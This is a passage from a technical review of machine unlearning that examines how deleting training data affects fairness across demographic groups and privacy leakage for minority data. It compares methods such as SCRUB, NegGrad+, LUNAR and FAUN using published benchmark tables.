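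Without reweighting, MIU may not have forgotten enough on FairFace. Its accuracy was 74.7% on the deleted photographs and 66.1% on new ones from the same group, a difference of 8.6 points. The original model had a difference of 7.8 points, and the retrained model had almost none. De Min and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on deleted photographs to the third term, which restores the group's accuracy, but restoring the group's accuracy would better explain an equal rise on both sets of photographs than a difference between them. With reweighting, the difference fell to 1.3 points.

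### Deleting data to reduce bias

In the experiments so far, unfairness was a side effect of deletion, but some researchers choose the forget set so that removing it will make the model fairer. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried this with three kinds of bias. In a dataset of bird species, they deleted photographs taken from a distance, because distance helped the model guess the species. In CIFAR-10, they added a red patch to half the pictures of birds and then deleted the patched pictures. In CelebA, they tried to break the link between being a woman and smiling.

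Their "gradient ascent" also trains on the retain set, so it is a form of NegGrad+. Their version of SCRUB is unusual because its teacher is a model trained only on the retain set, instead of the original model. Training pushes the student away from this retrained model's answers on the forget-set images, where it should match them.

The table shows how much each method changed the two fairness gaps relative to the original model. A negative number means a smaller gap.

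| Bias and method | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distant birds**, original | | | 78.7% |
| Retrained | −95% | −52% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent | −94% | −42% | 64.4% |
| SCRUB | −92% | −9% | 45.7% |
| **Red patch**, original | | | 85.5% |
| Retrained | −83% | −83% | 75.7% |
| Gradient ascent | +9% | +9% | 78.3% |
| SCRUB | −22% | −22% | 84.7% |
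| **Smiling women**, original | | | 94.2% |
| Retrained | +30% | −2% | 92.3% |
| Gradient ascent | −97% | −98% | 50.9% |
| SCRUB | −58% | +71% | 91.0% |

Demographic parity improved more than equalized odds for distant birds, and with SCRUB on smiling women the two metrics moved in opposite directions. This can happen whenever the trait the model predicts is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a set of photographs are smiling. A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 20 points and an equalized odds gap of zero. Predicting smiling for 50% of each group would close the first gap but open the second, because the classifier would have to miss some smiling women and label some unsmiling men as smiling.

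The best fairness figures in the table are the least useful, because they come from a model that did little better than guessing. After gradient ascent, the CelebA model was right 50.9% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Random guessing treats women and men alike, so both gaps almost disappear. Gradient ascent still had the highest CelebA score on the researchers' combined measure of forgetting, fairness, privacy, accuracy and speed.

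After retraining, the model recognised only 18% of the deleted photographs of distant birds, down from 81%. If these had been photographs of a group of people, the developer would have improved the model's demographic parity score by making it fail for most of them.

### Overshooting into the opposite bias

Instead of guessing which images cause a bias, a developer can estimate the effect of removing each training example. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, did this with influence functions, which use the gradient and curvature of the loss to predict how a model would change if an example were missing. For a demographic parity gap F, the estimated effect of removing example z is proportional to

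(gradient of F) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that removing z would narrow the gap. In small models, the estimates closely matched what happened when the researchers retrained without each example.

Removing the most harmful examples can reverse a gap between groups instead of closing it. Suppose women receive favourable decisions 10 percentage points less often than men, and each of 20 training examples adds one point to this gap. If the effects add together, removing ten of the examples closes the gap, and removing all 20 creates a 10-point gap in women's favour. Qiao and colleagues warn of such reversals, especially when a method treats borderline examples as though they were as harmful as the worst ones. They also found that removing an example could improve fairness without improving accuracy.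 On a dataset of people's incomes, the effects on fairness and accuracy had a correlation of only −0.11.

Their remedy gives each example a weight instead of either keeping or removing it. They choose weights that reduce the gap as much as possible, with two limits. The predicted reduction can't exceed the current gap, which guards against reversing it, and the predicted validation loss can't rise. In their tests on tabular data and text, the weighted versions of nine unlearning methods, including SCRUB and a combination of gradient ascent and fine-tuning, produced fairer models than the versions that removed whole examples. This approach suits developers who want to correct a model, but not people who have a right to deletion, because their data might only lose some of its influence.

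### Does the forget set or the algorithm decide who is harmed?

When losing the data is harmful in itself, the forget set largely determines the direction of the effect. In De Min and colleagues' experiments with half or 90% of a group deleted, retraining and every unlearning method lowered the group's accuracy on all three datasets unless they used reweighting. The size of the drop depended on the method. With half the group deleted, unlearning lowered the group's accuracy by about 4 to 10 points on CelebA, 3 to 17 on Waterbirds and 2 to 11 on FairFace.

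The algorithm matters more when the deletion does little harm. After the five-image deletion on Waterbirds, nearly all of SCRUB's effect came from the method. The algorithm can also make a deletion meant to reduce bias increase it instead. Retraining without the images of birds with red patches made the model much fairer, but using gradient ascent to unlearn the same images made the original model slightly less fair.

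De Min and colleagues tested neither gradient-free methods nor NegGrad+, so their results don't show whether gradient-free methods would do better or worse. If half of the blond men withdrew at random, their average features would be almost the same as those of the blond men who stayed. The direction between these two averages would be mostly noise, so a projection like Refusal Vector would forget very little by removing it. The direction between blond men and everyone else would be much clearer, but removing it would affect the men who stayed as much as the men who left.

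## Do the same effects appear in models that answer questions about people?

Some of the same effects appear in these models. Language models made to forget fictional people also lose knowledge about similar people they should remember. When the deleted people all come from one group, a model that answers questions about photographs can also start guessing differently about strangers from that group. In the main test of this, retraining without the deleted people usually made the bias worse.

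### Forgetting invented authors

Researchers often test unlearning on invented people, because a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. *TOFU* (2024) introduced a set of 200 invented authors. A language model trains on questions and answers about all of them, then has to forget some. The methods tested included gradient difference, the language-model version of NegGrad+. As the model forgot, its answers about the remaining invented authors also got much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its answers about general facts hardly changed.

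Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran the same kind of test alongside a retrained model. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones after a model forgot 5% of the authors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Remaining invented authors | Real authors | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
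| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SimNPO | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Retraining cost almost nothing, so nearly all the damage came from the unlearning methods.

SimNPO is Fan and colleagues' own method. It adds a brake to gradient ascent by multiplying each forgotten answer's gradient by

2q^β / (1 + q^β) × 1/n,

where n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, q is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean), and β is an adjustable setting. If β is 2, the first factor drops from 0.90 to 0.02 as q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Training therefore slows down on answers that the model has mostly forgotten. Like gradient difference, SimNPO also trains on the retain set.

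### A benchmark for group-skewed deletion

In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher and colleagues introduce FAIRGET, a benchmark that tests what happens when the people whose data is deleted come mostly from one demographic group, which TOFU doesn't test. They generated more than 450,000 artificial faces, used a classifier to label each by age, gender and ethnicity, and selected 4,000 so that every combination was equally common. They gave each face a name, birthplace, job and other attributes. They assigned political leanings at random, so men and women were equally likely to be right-wing.

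They trained two models that accept images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, to answer questions about these people. They then tried to make each model forget half of one group, such as half of the right-wing men. They gave every unlearning method the same computing time and kept each method's best run from several settings.

To measure bias, they asked the models about people who were not in the training data. For right-wing men, the demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between

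the share of men the model calls right-wing and the share of everyone else it calls right-wing.

You can't tell a person's politics from their face in this benchmark, so an unbiased model should guess "right-wing" equally often for both groups. Demographic parity therefore suits this task, though it didn't suit the CLIP experiment. It also matters that the model wasn't trained on the people shown, because a model can memorise the correct answers for people in its training data, which would hide its bias.

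The gap doesn't show which group the model favours, so a bias could reverse without changing the score. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that unlearning without additional constraints reversed gender bias in every language model tested.

### Is LUNAR gradient-free?

FAIRGET includes gradient ascent and gradient difference but not SCRUB. The closest thing to a gradient-free method among its baselines is LUNAR, which starts with a calculation much like the one behind CLIP's Refusal Vector. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, record a model's internal activations on two sets of prompts: questions about the forget set, and questions that the model already declines to answer. They then compute

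r = (average activation on declined questions) − (average activation on the forget set).

Adding r to the activations for a forgotten person should make the model respond that it can't answer. *TULIP* (2026) describes the same method with an adjustable multiplier on r.

LUNAR uses gradient descent to train a weight matrix in a selected layer, rather than adding r each time the model runs. It trains the matrix so that activations for forgotten people move by r while those for everyone else stay the same. The rest of the model stays frozen. LUNAR is therefore a hybrid of gradient-free and gradient-based unlearning.

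They also show that the training step isn't strictly necessary. If the loss uses squared distances, a formula gives the best matrix directly:

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA.

Here H contains the layer's inputs, A contains the target outputs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so Shen and colleagues prefer gradient descent. A developer who used the formula would have a gradient-free version of LUNAR with the same target and probably similar side effects, so the choice of target may matter more in this case than the use of gradients.

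### The results for two groups

The tables below show accuracy (%) on questions about the deleted people and the remaining people, and the demographic parity gap (percentage points). For low-net-worth adults, the gap is the difference between how often the model guesses "low net worth" for adults and how often it does so for everyone else.

"Random answers" trains the model on incorrect answers about deleted people, and "I don't know" trains it to decline. FTTP is a variant of gradient ascent for models that handle images and text. MIU, De Min and colleagues' method, needs group labels. FAUN is Orsingher and colleagues' own method.

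**Qwen2.5-VL-7B**

| | Right-wing men: deleted | Remaining | Gap | Low-net-worth adults: deleted | Remaining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 67.2 | 4.25 | 74.6 | 67.2 | 4.35 |
| Retrained | 17.2 | 67.6 | 30.42 | 17.1 | 66.3 | 17.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.1 | 57.5 | 1.24 | 51.4 | 46.8 | 7.16 |
| Gradient difference | 40.4 | 58.0 | 16.35 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 11.70 |
| SimNPO | 42.8 | 61.8 | 6.61 | 42.3 | 60.5 | 7.30 |
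| FTTP | 40.1 | 54.5 | 5.26 | 44.2 | 56.9 | 13.54 |
| Random answers | 39.8 | 59.0 | 2.51 | 43.9 | 64.1 | 10.91 |
| "I don't know" | 61.5 | 74.8 | 13.76 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 19.8 | 16.7 | 5.93 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 7.56 |
| MIU | 16.9 | 68.1 | 13.62 | 22.2 | 68.6 | 11.70 |
| FAUN | 34.8 | 57.6 | 0.18 | 42.0 | 63.8 | 7.10 |

**Idefics3-8B**

| | Right-wing men: deleted | Remaining | Gap | Low-net-worth adults: deleted | Remaining | Gap |
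|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 64.8 | 7.08 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 0.78 |
| Retrained | 17.9 | 60.8 | 22.00 | 18.4 | 64.0 | 12.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.3 | 57.7 | 9.12 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 1.12 |
| Gradient difference | 30.4 | 51.6 | 2.55 | 26.7 | 43.2 | 6.52 |
| SimNPO | 34.0 | 53.6 | 25.19 | 33.7 | 51.1 | 4.90 |
| FTTP | 31.0 | 46.4 | 7.83 | 37.1 | 53.4 | 10.04 |
| Random answers | 20.8 | 37.1 | 15.61 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 6.58 |
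| "I don't know" | 55.9 | 70.9 | 7.43 | 57.2 | 71.3 | 15.81 |
| LUNAR | 69.8 | 65.1 | 8.53 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 0.02 |
| MIU | 29.5 | 63.0 | 8.49 | 53.8 | 65.0 | 12.80 |
| FAUN | 29.8 | 50.8 | 1.02 | 32.0 | 52.5 | 6.35 |

These figures come from the paper's main tables, but its appendix swaps the original and retrained results between the two groups for both Qwen and Idefics. On Qwen, for example, the appendix lists the 30.42-point gap for low-net-worth adults and the 17.65-point gap for right-wing men. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so we can't tell which version is right. In both versions, retraining widened the gap for both groups on both models.

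Accuracy on questions about the remaining people is averaged over all of them, so it doesn't show whether the models got worse on the remaining right-wing men. The parity gap can't show this either, because it measures guesses about strangers.

### Small gaps for the wrong reasons

Gradient ascent left a gap of only 1.24 points for right-wing men in Qwen, but this doesn't show that it can delete data fairly, because most of the deleted men's influence may have remained. The model still answered 63.1% of questions about them correctly, compared with 17.2% after retraining. It also became less accurate about everyone else.

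LUNAR failed in opposite ways on the two models. It made Idefics forget hardly anyone, but it made Qwen forget most of the information it should have retained about other people. Orsingher and colleagues note that LUNAR sometimes made the model refuse every question about people's identities.

A model that refuses most questions can have a small parity gap even if the answers it does give are very biased. Suppose a model calls 20% of men and 50% of women right-wing, a gap of 30 points. If it refuses four out of five questions about each group, these shares fall to 4% and 10%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points. "I don't know" training may have had this effect on Qwen for low-net-worth adults, where the gap was 0.04 points but accuracy on the remaining people was only 16.6%.

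LUNAR had done much better in its developers' tests. They scored each method by its distance from an ideal result, in which the model gives perfect answers about the retain set and no correct answers about the forget set, so a score of zero is best. On questions about invented contracts, LUNAR scored 5.9 with Qwen2-7B, an earlier model, compared with 30.6 for gradient difference and 33.0 for retraining. Retraining scored badly partly because the retrained model guessed instead of declining to answer, and some guesses overlapped with the correct answers. The developers were therefore aiming for a different result from the one retraining produces.

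The FAIRGET comparison may have put LUNAR at a disadvantage. Orsingher and colleagues tried learning rates of up to 0.001, whereas Shen and colleagues used 0.01 in five of their six combinations of model and dataset. A higher rate might have made Idefics forget more, but it probably wouldn't have helped Qwen, which had already forgotten too much. FAIRGET also required LUNAR to forget half of a group, while one of Shen and colleagues' tests required it to forget a single invented author. An average over so many people may mostly reflect what they share with the people the model should remember.

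### Similar forgetting, different gaps

Four gradient-based methods made Qwen forget right-wing men to about the same extent, so their parity gaps can be compared more fairly. After unlearning with random answers, FTTP, gradient difference or SimNPO, the model answered between 39.8% and 42.8% of questions about the deleted men correctly. The parity gaps ranged from 2.51 points with random answers to 16.35 with gradient difference. Using gradients therefore doesn't determine the size of the gap.

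The ranking also depends on the model and the group. For right-wing men, SimNPO's gap was 10 points smaller than gradient difference's on Qwen, but 23 points larger on Idefics. On Qwen, random answers had the smallest gap of these four methods for right-wing men, but SimNPO had the smallest for low-net-worth adults.

Some of this variation may be due to chance. Orsingher and colleagues also deleted different shares of single Asian people from Qwen's training data. The original model had a gap of 4.64 points, and the results after deletion were:

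| Share of group deleted | Retrained | Gradient difference | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.85 | 21.41 | 7.25 |
| 50% | 6.36 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| 90% | 29.59 | 11.79 | 5.54 |

For all three methods, deleting 10% of the group led to a larger gap than deleting 50%. This suggests that the gap doesn't depend only on how skewed the deletion was, because it should then have grown as more people were deleted. The tables give only one result per method, with no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is fairer than another.

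Orsingher and colleagues tested four groups on both models; the other two were single Asian people and tall women. Retraining widened the gap in seven of the eight tests, and gradient difference widened it in five. The gap was smaller after gradient difference than after retraining in all eight. But gradient difference also forgot less each time, so some of its apparent advantage may come from the deleted people's data still influencing the model.

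Gradient difference also damaged abilities that FAIRGET's questions don't measure. Unlearning right-wing men with this method reduced Qwen's score on the reasoning part of a general image-question test from 671.8 to 246.4, while SimNPO reduced it to 478.6.

### Why retraining can increase bias

Deleting people from one group makes the remaining data less balanced. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are right-wing. If half of the right-wing men withdraw, only 25 of the remaining 75 men are right-wing, or 33%, compared with 50% of the women. A model that learned these shares exactly would have a parity gap of about 17 points. If men and women started with a different but equal right-wing share, and half of the right-wing men still withdrew, the gap would not be noticeably larger.

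The appendix's figure of 17.65 for right-wing men on Qwen is close to this limit. The main table's figure of 30.42 is well above it, which would suggest that the retrained model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. This could happen if the model usually gives the answer it assigns the highest probability. When only a third of the men it trained on are right-wing, it might answer "right-wing" for far fewer than a third of the men it was not trained on.

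In either case, an unlearning method can't both match the retrained model and keep the original balance.

Orsingher and colleagues' overall score combines these two goals. It averages six numbers, and the published averages are consistent with using the retrained model as the ideal for forgetting, remaining knowledge and privacy, but zero as the ideal for the parity gap. For right-wing men on Qwen, FAUN scores 8.72 and gradient difference 12.85 (lower is better). If the retrained model's parity gap were the ideal instead of zero, FAUN would score about 13.7 and gradient difference about 12.5. Gradient difference would then be the best method that doesn't need group labels, even though its parity gap is 16 points larger than FAUN's. The two methods also switch order if this calculation uses the appendix's figures for the retrained model.

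This conflict arises only when the reference is ordinary retraining, so developers can avoid it by choosing a different reference. Oesterling and colleagues compared their method with both ordinary retraining and retraining that adds a fairness term to the loss, and aimed to match the latter. Another option is De Min and colleagues' reweighting. In the example above, counting each remaining right-wing man twice would restore the 50% share. Neither approach uses the deleted people's data, so deletion doesn't have to make a model less fair.

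### Separating people from their group

FAUN tries to make a model forget individuals without changing what it associates with their group. It starts by calculating a direction for each deleted person i:

u_i = (average activation for person i) − (average activation for the retain set).

During training, FAUN adds a multiple of this direction to the activations for a question about a retained person, which makes them more like the activations for the deleted person. It then trains the model to still give the correct answer about the retained person. The model learns to respond to activations like the deleted person's with someone else's answers. FAUN stops adding the direction after training. Like LUNAR, it uses both geometry and gradients.

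Used alone, this procedure can change what the model associates with the whole group. If all the deleted people are right-wing men, their directions will include features the men share, and the model may learn to connect these features with the retained people's answers.

FAUN therefore tries to identify the shared features and remove them from each direction. It uses principal component analysis to divide the training activations into perpendicular components, then checks which ones are strongest in the deleted people's average. Because these people come mostly from one group, Orsingher and colleagues assume that the strongest components describe the group. They keep only the weaker ones, which form the columns of a matrix V, and replace each direction with

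VVᵀu_i.

Suppose two deleted men have the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so they share the first component. Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which describe only how the two men differ. This doesn't require group labels, but the features that the deleted people share must match their group membership.

Orsingher and colleagues tested the parts of FAUN separately by making Qwen forget right-wing men:

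| | Deleted men | Remaining people | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 31.4% | 58.3% | 23.32 |
| Steering with simple component removal | 38.7% | 62.9% | 18.28 |
| Steering with group component removal | 34.8% | 57.6% | 0.16 |

The simpler version analyses only the deleted people and removes the components that vary least among them, on the assumption that these describe the group. It forgot less than steering alone, and its gap was only slightly smaller. Removing the components strongest in the deleted people's average reduced the gap almost to zero, with only slightly less forgetting than steering alone.

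FAUN didn't work this well in every test. Its parity gap was smaller than the original model's in only four of the eight combinations of group and model. When FAUN was used to remove tall women from Idefics, the gap grew from 1.43 points to 10.57. When right-wing men made up three-quarters of a more varied forget set on Qwen, FAUN's gap was 8.15 points, though SimNPO's was larger, at 20.22. FAUN also left the models with more knowledge of the deleted people than retraining did.

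FAUN and CLIP's Refusal Vector both use projection. Refusal Vector is meant to make a model forget a group, while FAUN is meant to make it forget individuals without changing how it represents their group.

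## Is a minority's data forgotten as completely as everyone else's?

A minority's data is usually forgotten less completely than everyone else's. Models tend to memorise unusual examples more strongly, and attackers can often still detect traces of them after unlearning. The main study of this problem tested NegGrad+, SCRUB and other gradient-based methods on language models. No one appears to have run a similar test on a gradient-free method.

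A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still expose one group's data. Suppose a model classifies 80% of each group's photographs correctly after unlearning, but is unusually confident about one group's deleted photographs. Membership inference could reveal that the model had trained on those photographs, but comparing accuracies would not reveal the problem.

### How to isolate minority data

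In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) define a minority as any part of the training data that shares an under-represented value, demographic or not. For emails from the energy company Enron, they used phone area codes and email domains. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while Allentown's, 484, appears once. For judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, they used the year. These are only stand-ins for demographic groups.

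They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 10,000 texts and made it forget 100 of them. They chose the 100 in three ways:

- "Random" is a random selection of emails containing phone numbers.
- "Canary" is the same emails, but with each area code changed to the rarest one before training.
- "Minority" is real emails with the rarest area codes.

The random and canary emails differ only in their area codes, so any difference in privacy between them must come from the codes. The minority emails may also differ in other ways, but they are real data.

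### Attacks and results

Each of the three attacks scores a text for signs that the model trained on it. The first uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on training data. The second divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. The third, Min-K%, uses only the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, since unseen texts tend to contain more very unlikely tokens.

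An attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random forgotten text as more familiar than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Wei and colleagues define leakage as

(AUC after unlearning − AUC after retraining) / AUC after retraining.

A score of zero is ideal. A positive score means the model has forgotten too little, and a negative score means it has forgotten too much, which can also reveal the deletion.

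The table shows leakage under Min-K% for GPT-2 and the phone numbers. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts new text, so lower is better. The figure is the worst of the three cases.

| Method | Random | Canary | Minority | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 | 12.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.293 | 0.435 | 0.511 | 12.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 13.0 |
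| Fine-tuning the last layers | 0.298 | 0.435 | 0.514 | 12.7 |
| Random labels | 0.258 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 14.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 14.1 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 | 13.9 |
| Retraining the last layers | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 23.7 |

Every method leaked more about the canary and minority emails than about the random ones. Leakage was at least 20% higher in most comparisons across all datasets, attacks and models.

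NegGrad+ and SCRUB barely reduced leakage. Their forget losses had weights of only 0.001 and 0.01, so larger weights might have reduced leakage further. In this experiment, the two methods mostly preserved an inequality already present in the original model.

Unlearning methods could also create a new disparity. When NegGrad+ was used to make the larger model, Llama-2 7B, forget court records, leakage was 0.026 for random records, which is close to ideal, but −0.663 for records from the rarest years. A developer who tested only random records would have concluded that the method worked.

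### How large is the gap?

The leakage score exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it divides by the retrained model's AUC, which is lower for rare data. These are the AUCs behind SCRUB's scores:

| | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.457 | 0.409 | 0.309 |
| After SCRUB | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.472 |
| Difference | 0.135 | 0.184 | 0.163 |

Without the division, SCRUB's excess leakage falls from 52% to 36% for canaries and from 78% to 21% for minority emails. For gradient ascent, the difference is smaller for minority emails (0.053) than for random ones (0.069). With 100 emails in each forget set and one random seed, small differences may be due to chance. The canary result is the most convincing because the texts are otherwise identical.

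After SCRUB, the AUC for minority emails was 0.472, so an attacker who applied one cut-off to every email would do slightly worse than guessing. Emails with rare numbers look unfamiliar to a model that wasn't trained on them, and training made them look only about average. To exploit this, an attacker would need to estimate how familiar each email would have looked without training, as the attacks in later audits do.

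### Why random forget sets hide the problem

GPT-2 can learn from thousands of other emails that 713 is a likely area code, but it can learn a rare code only from the few emails that contain it. The AUCs fit this explanation. When the model had not been trained on the canaries, they looked less familiar than the random emails. After training, they looked equally familiar, so training on the canaries changed the model's response more than training on the random emails did.

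Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, explain why such examples take longer to forget. They calculate an example's "privacy loss" from the size of its gradients throughout training. This loss bounds how much the example could have changed the model. For unlearning by noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, they prove that the number of steps sufficient to forget an example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss. In their experiments, privacy loss also predicted which examples were harder to forget with ordinary fine-tuning. If a developer runs the same number of steps for everyone, the examples with the highest privacy losses will be the least forgotten.

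These examples have little effect on an average, and a randomly chosen forget set is unlikely to include a rare email.

But rarity doesn't always make data harder to forget. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained language models on invented biographies and repeated some ten times as often as others. The more repeated biographies were harder to unlearn. After unlearning, one model answered questions about both groups equally badly, but it could still complete the more repeated biographies about 20 percentage points better. This doesn't contradict the Enron results, because a person's data can be unusual and still appear many times. Data about an unusual person whose details appear on many websites might be the hardest to forget.

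### Privacy, usefulness and cost

Wei and colleagues limited each method to the computation needed for ten passes through the forget set, and stopped earlier if perplexity on the training data rose by more than one point. Retraining GPT-2 with the same budget kept Min-K% leakage to 0.188 or less, but raised perplexity to 23.4.

They concluded that Langevin unlearning offered the best balance. This method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise during both the original training and fine-tuning on the retain set. Gradient ascent did about as well on phone numbers but damaged the model much more in the email-domain experiment. Even on phone numbers, four passes through the forget set pushed the model's perplexity above 30.

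But most of Langevin unlearning's advantage existed before any unlearning. Minority leakage was 0.268 in the noisily trained model, and unlearning reduced it only to 0.264. The result is better evidence for training with noise than for this way of unlearning, and it doesn't help a developer whose model was trained without noise. Even with noise, leakage was 65% higher for minority emails than for random ones.

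Gu, He and Chen (2025) found in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* that existing unlearning methods may weaken the privacy of retained records, even in models trained with noise to protect it.

### What later audits changed

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed that attacks tailored to each example find much more leakage than attacks that treat all examples alike. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* combined this approach with a search for the most exposed examples. It picked 600 CIFAR-10 images that a network had memorised strongly and 600 that the network hadn't, then trained 90 models to estimate how each image's score depends on whether a model has unlearned the image or never seen it.

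The table shows the share of deleted images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen images. "Memorised, mixed" means that the researchers deleted memorised images together with ordinary ones but attacked only the memorised ones.

| Method | Random | Memorised, alone | Memorised, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |
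| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |

These results extend the concern to images and show a difference between NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which had looked almost the same on GPT-2. They also suggest that people whose data is unusual may get less protection when a developer processes their deletion requests together with everyone else's. The paper suggests that averaging gradients over a batch may make each update too weak to remove the memorised images. This would fit the results for SCRUB and gradient ascent, but not those for NegGrad+, which leaked about as much whether or not requests were processed together.

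Accuracy was a poor guide to privacy in the mixed test. Forget-set accuracy after SCRUB and after gradient ascent differed from the retrained model's by almost the same amount (7.5 and 7.75 percentage points), but the attack identified more than twice as many images after gradient ascent as after SCRUB.

The audit selected images by how strongly the network had memorised them, so it doesn't show which demographic groups are most exposed. In *FaLW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning when some classes have many deletions and others few. They found that unlearning matched retraining least closely for the classes with the fewest deletions, though these classes weren't rare in the training data.

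*PrivUn* (2026) returned to the Enron emails and questioned the use of Min-K%, an attack that tests whether a model trained on a whole text. Someone whose phone number is in an email may care more about whether the model will reveal the number, so *PrivUn* tests whether an attacker can recover personal details by prompting the model with examples or by fine-tuning it. A minority-aware version of this test would be more informative than another comparison of AUCs.

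### The people who stay

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and L1-sparse each increased leakage for more than half of the retained training examples. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tested five algorithms on six datasets and found added risks to retained data when an attacker could compare a model's predictions before and after unlearning.

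The effect of unlearning on privacy depends on the method. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to protect the people most exposed to these attacks. Gradient ascent often weakened the signs that anyone's data had been used in training, while SFTC could strengthen those signs for retained data.

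Unlearning may also make a model less accurate for people with unusual data that remains in the training set. In the CIFAR-10 audit, a retrained model correctly classified 96% of the memorised images that remained in the training data, compared with 81% after NegGrad+, 70% after SCRUB and 45% after L1-sparse. Accuracy over all retained images was at least 94% in every case. L1-sparse protected deleted images best but lost the most accuracy on the unusual images that remained.

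### What gradient-free edits leave behind

Researchers have tested a few related methods with membership inference attacks, but apparently not separately for each group. *Pre-Forgettable Models*, which deletes classes by removing their prompts, used an attack based on the model's confidence. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026), whose method removes components from a network's features, used two stronger attacks.

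We can work out part of the answer without an experiment for edits that act only on outputs. The Prompt Erasure edit that Haruna and colleagues tested leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so an attack that uses the photographs' vectors or remaining scores must succeed exactly as often as before. If it could identify 5% of the majority's training photographs and 20% of a minority's before the edit, it could identify the same percentages afterwards.

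Someone who sees only the final label has less information, but hiding the scores would provide much of that protection without any unlearning. Refusal Vector removes only one direction from the image vectors, and anyone with the original encoder can skip the edit. Neither edit can remove the influence of a person's photograph from CLIP's weights, though it is unknown whether CLIP was trained on the CelebA photographs.

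Kodge and colleagues' projection changes a network's weights, so it could remove some memorised information. But it targets directions that explain much of the variation among the forgotten examples. Details that the network memorised about one unusual person may explain very little of that variation, so the projection could leave them in place. No one seems to have tested this.

Training the weights doesn't guarantee removal either, since relearning recovered forgotten classes. Cosma and Finke found that gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB all passed an average membership test on tabular data but left small traces in the networks' internal vectors. None of the methods they tested on face-recognition models fully removed the signs of memorisation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a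 language model's weights to the forgotten material. Three of the 12 methods changed it by less than 0.1%.
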